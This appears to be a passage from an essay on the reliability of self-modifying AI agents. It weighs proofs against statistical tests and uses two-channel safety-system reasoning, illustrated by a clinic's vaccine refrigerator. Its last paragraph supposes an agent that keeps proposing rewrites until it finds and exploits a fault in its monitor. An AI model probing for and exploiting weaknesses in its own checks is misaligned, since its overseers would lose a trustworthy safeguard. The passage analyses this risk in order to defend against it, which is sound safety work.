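To keep the total risk of changing the system's goals below 5% over 50 rewrites, each rewrite may add only about 0.1%. Over a million rewrites, the limit for each is about one in 20 million.

Independence is doubtful, though, when every rewrite has to meet the same specification. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the specification has a serious loophole, and that if it does, each rewrite has a 20% chance of using it. The first rewrite then has the same 1% risk as before (5% × 20%). But after 50 rewrites, the total is

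5% × (1 − 0.8⁵⁰) ≈ 5%

The total is 5%, much lower than 39.5%, because the rewrites share one possible cause of failure. It is also harder to reduce, because every rewrite that uses the loophole is correctly proved. Better proofs would not help, and only improving the specification would lower the total. With the same 1% risk per rewrite, the total could be as high as 50% if no two rewrites could fail together.

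### The argument that proofs are necessary

The best argument for requiring proofs is that even rare errors add up over many rewrites. Suppose a person planned a billion small improvements to their own brain and checked each with careful but ordinary reasoning. They would either make some mistakes and might end up with different values, or realize they could not be sure enough and stop. An agent that relied on reviews and tests would face the same choice, because no reviewer errs as rarely as once in 20 million decisions.

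Tests can't reach that level either when failures are rare. Regulators require that catastrophic failures in airliners happen no more than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. Testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Engineers avoid this by establishing good reasons to trust the software before testing it, and a proof that the code meets its specification can be one of them. If they are already 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, n hours without a failure support a prediction of about 10 × n more. Testing a self-modifying agent is harder still, because hours recorded with the old code may not apply to the new code.

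A proof covers every modelled input at once, and checking it is mechanical. The risk that the checker is faulty also counts only once across all rewrites, as long as the agent isn't searching for the checker's faults.

Jacob Steinhardt (then a machine learning graduate student) and others have objected that program analysis already handles complex systems, and that an agent can propose only changes that are easy to reason about. This is a good reason to expect proofs to be feasible, but it isn't an alternative to proof, since such analysis is itself a form of it.

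Statistics is a more serious rival. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof for each rewrite with a test that it raises the average score on a fixed objective. The designers choose a total error budget, δ, and attempt number k may use only

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

These shares never add up to more than δ. So if each test is valid given everything that happened before it, the chance of ever accepting a rewrite that isn't an improvement is at most δ, however many attempts there are and even if they aren't independent. If δ is 5%, for example, the first attempt may use 2.5% and the fiftieth about 0.002%.

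The tests get stricter, but their cost grows slowly. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a rewrite raises the average by μ, and the designers accept a probability β of missing the improvement. In one version of the method, it is enough for the number of paired tests to exceed

(2 / μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

For a gain of 0.02 and a 10% chance of missing it, this is about 59,000 tests for the first attempt, 116,000 for the fiftieth and 335,000 for the billionth. So a large number of rewrites is not enough to show that proofs are necessary. But careless testing fails quickly. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, a system adopted any change that looked better on eight paired tests. In 76.5% of the runs, each with 40 proposals, it accepted at least one change that was not an improvement.

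But the statistical guarantee covers only an average. A rewrite could raise the refrigerator's average daily score by 0.02 and still spoil all the vaccine one day in 10,000, because those days lower the average by at most 0.0001. The argument for proofs is therefore strongest when code must never do a certain thing, even in rare conditions, over a very large number of rewrites. No other known method gives enough confidence in the code then. Wu and colleagues' guarantee also needs a fixed objective and a verifier that the agent cannot change, so neither method protects the clinic from a bad objective.

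### Pairing a tested agent with a simple verified system

Designers can combine a complex system that they test with a simple one that they prove correct. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) studied such combinations in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of software, and regulators required it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

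If both systems were complex, we could not simply multiply their failure rates, because some situations are difficult for any design, so the second system is more likely to fail when the first has failed. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues repeat this warning in a later paper, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by considering the probability, p_B, that the simple system, B, has any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. For the complex system, A, p_A is the probability that it fails on a random demand.

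1. The whole system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Once p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the chance that A fails on this demand.
4. The probability that the whole system fails on a random demand is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

In practice, people have to estimate both numbers, and a misunderstanding of the requirements could affect both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for faults that A and B share, and assume that such a fault makes the whole system fail. The bound becomes

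C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the estimates if there is no shared fault. With values they consider plausible, C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands.

For the refrigerator, A could be the agent and B a simple thermostat that has its own sensor and also switches the compressor on when the cabinet gets too warm. The bound would cover overheating that the compressor can prevent, but not a thermostat that freezes the vaccine by running the compressor unnecessarily, which Littlewood and Rushby treat as a separate kind of failure.

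The bound also depends on what "perfect" means, and a system with a valid proof may not be perfect because its specification may be wrong. If the agent refuses every delivery and the thermostat keeps the empty cabinet cold, both meet the specification, but the clinic has no vaccine. With a 5% chance of such a shared fault, C is 0.05 and the bound is about 5%, however good the thermostat is. The result therefore doesn't apply when an agent and its backup are judged by the same faulty specification.

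A second system can still help if it checks something closer to the goal. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005, although it had plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer controlling fuel transfer could not send its commands, and another computer rejected a separate low-fuel warning because of a mistaken rule about when to accept it. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, a property that comes from the aircraft's safety case rather than the software's requirements. Similarly, a separate program could count the clinic's usable doses and warn the staff when there are fewer than 40. It would detect the refused deliveries even though the agent's specification allows them.

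The choice of property can also be wrong. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover from the stall. It had done what its designers specified. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a property matches the event it stands for better in some cases than in others, so the match has its own reliability and cannot be part of the monitor's "perfection".

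Step 3 assumes that a fault in B doesn't make A more likely to fail. A self-modifying agent, unlike a reactor's protection system, may violate this assumption, because if it keeps proposing rewrites until the monitor passes one, it may find the fault and exploit it. Suppose the agent fails on one demand in 1,000 when the monitor is perfect but on half of them when it isn't. With a 1% chance of an imperfect monitor, the bound is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%, which is 500 times the product of 10⁻³ and 10⁻². To justify multiplying the two numbers, the designers would have to keep the monitor's output out of the process that selects rewrites, and test the agent again after each rewrite to get a new value for p_A.
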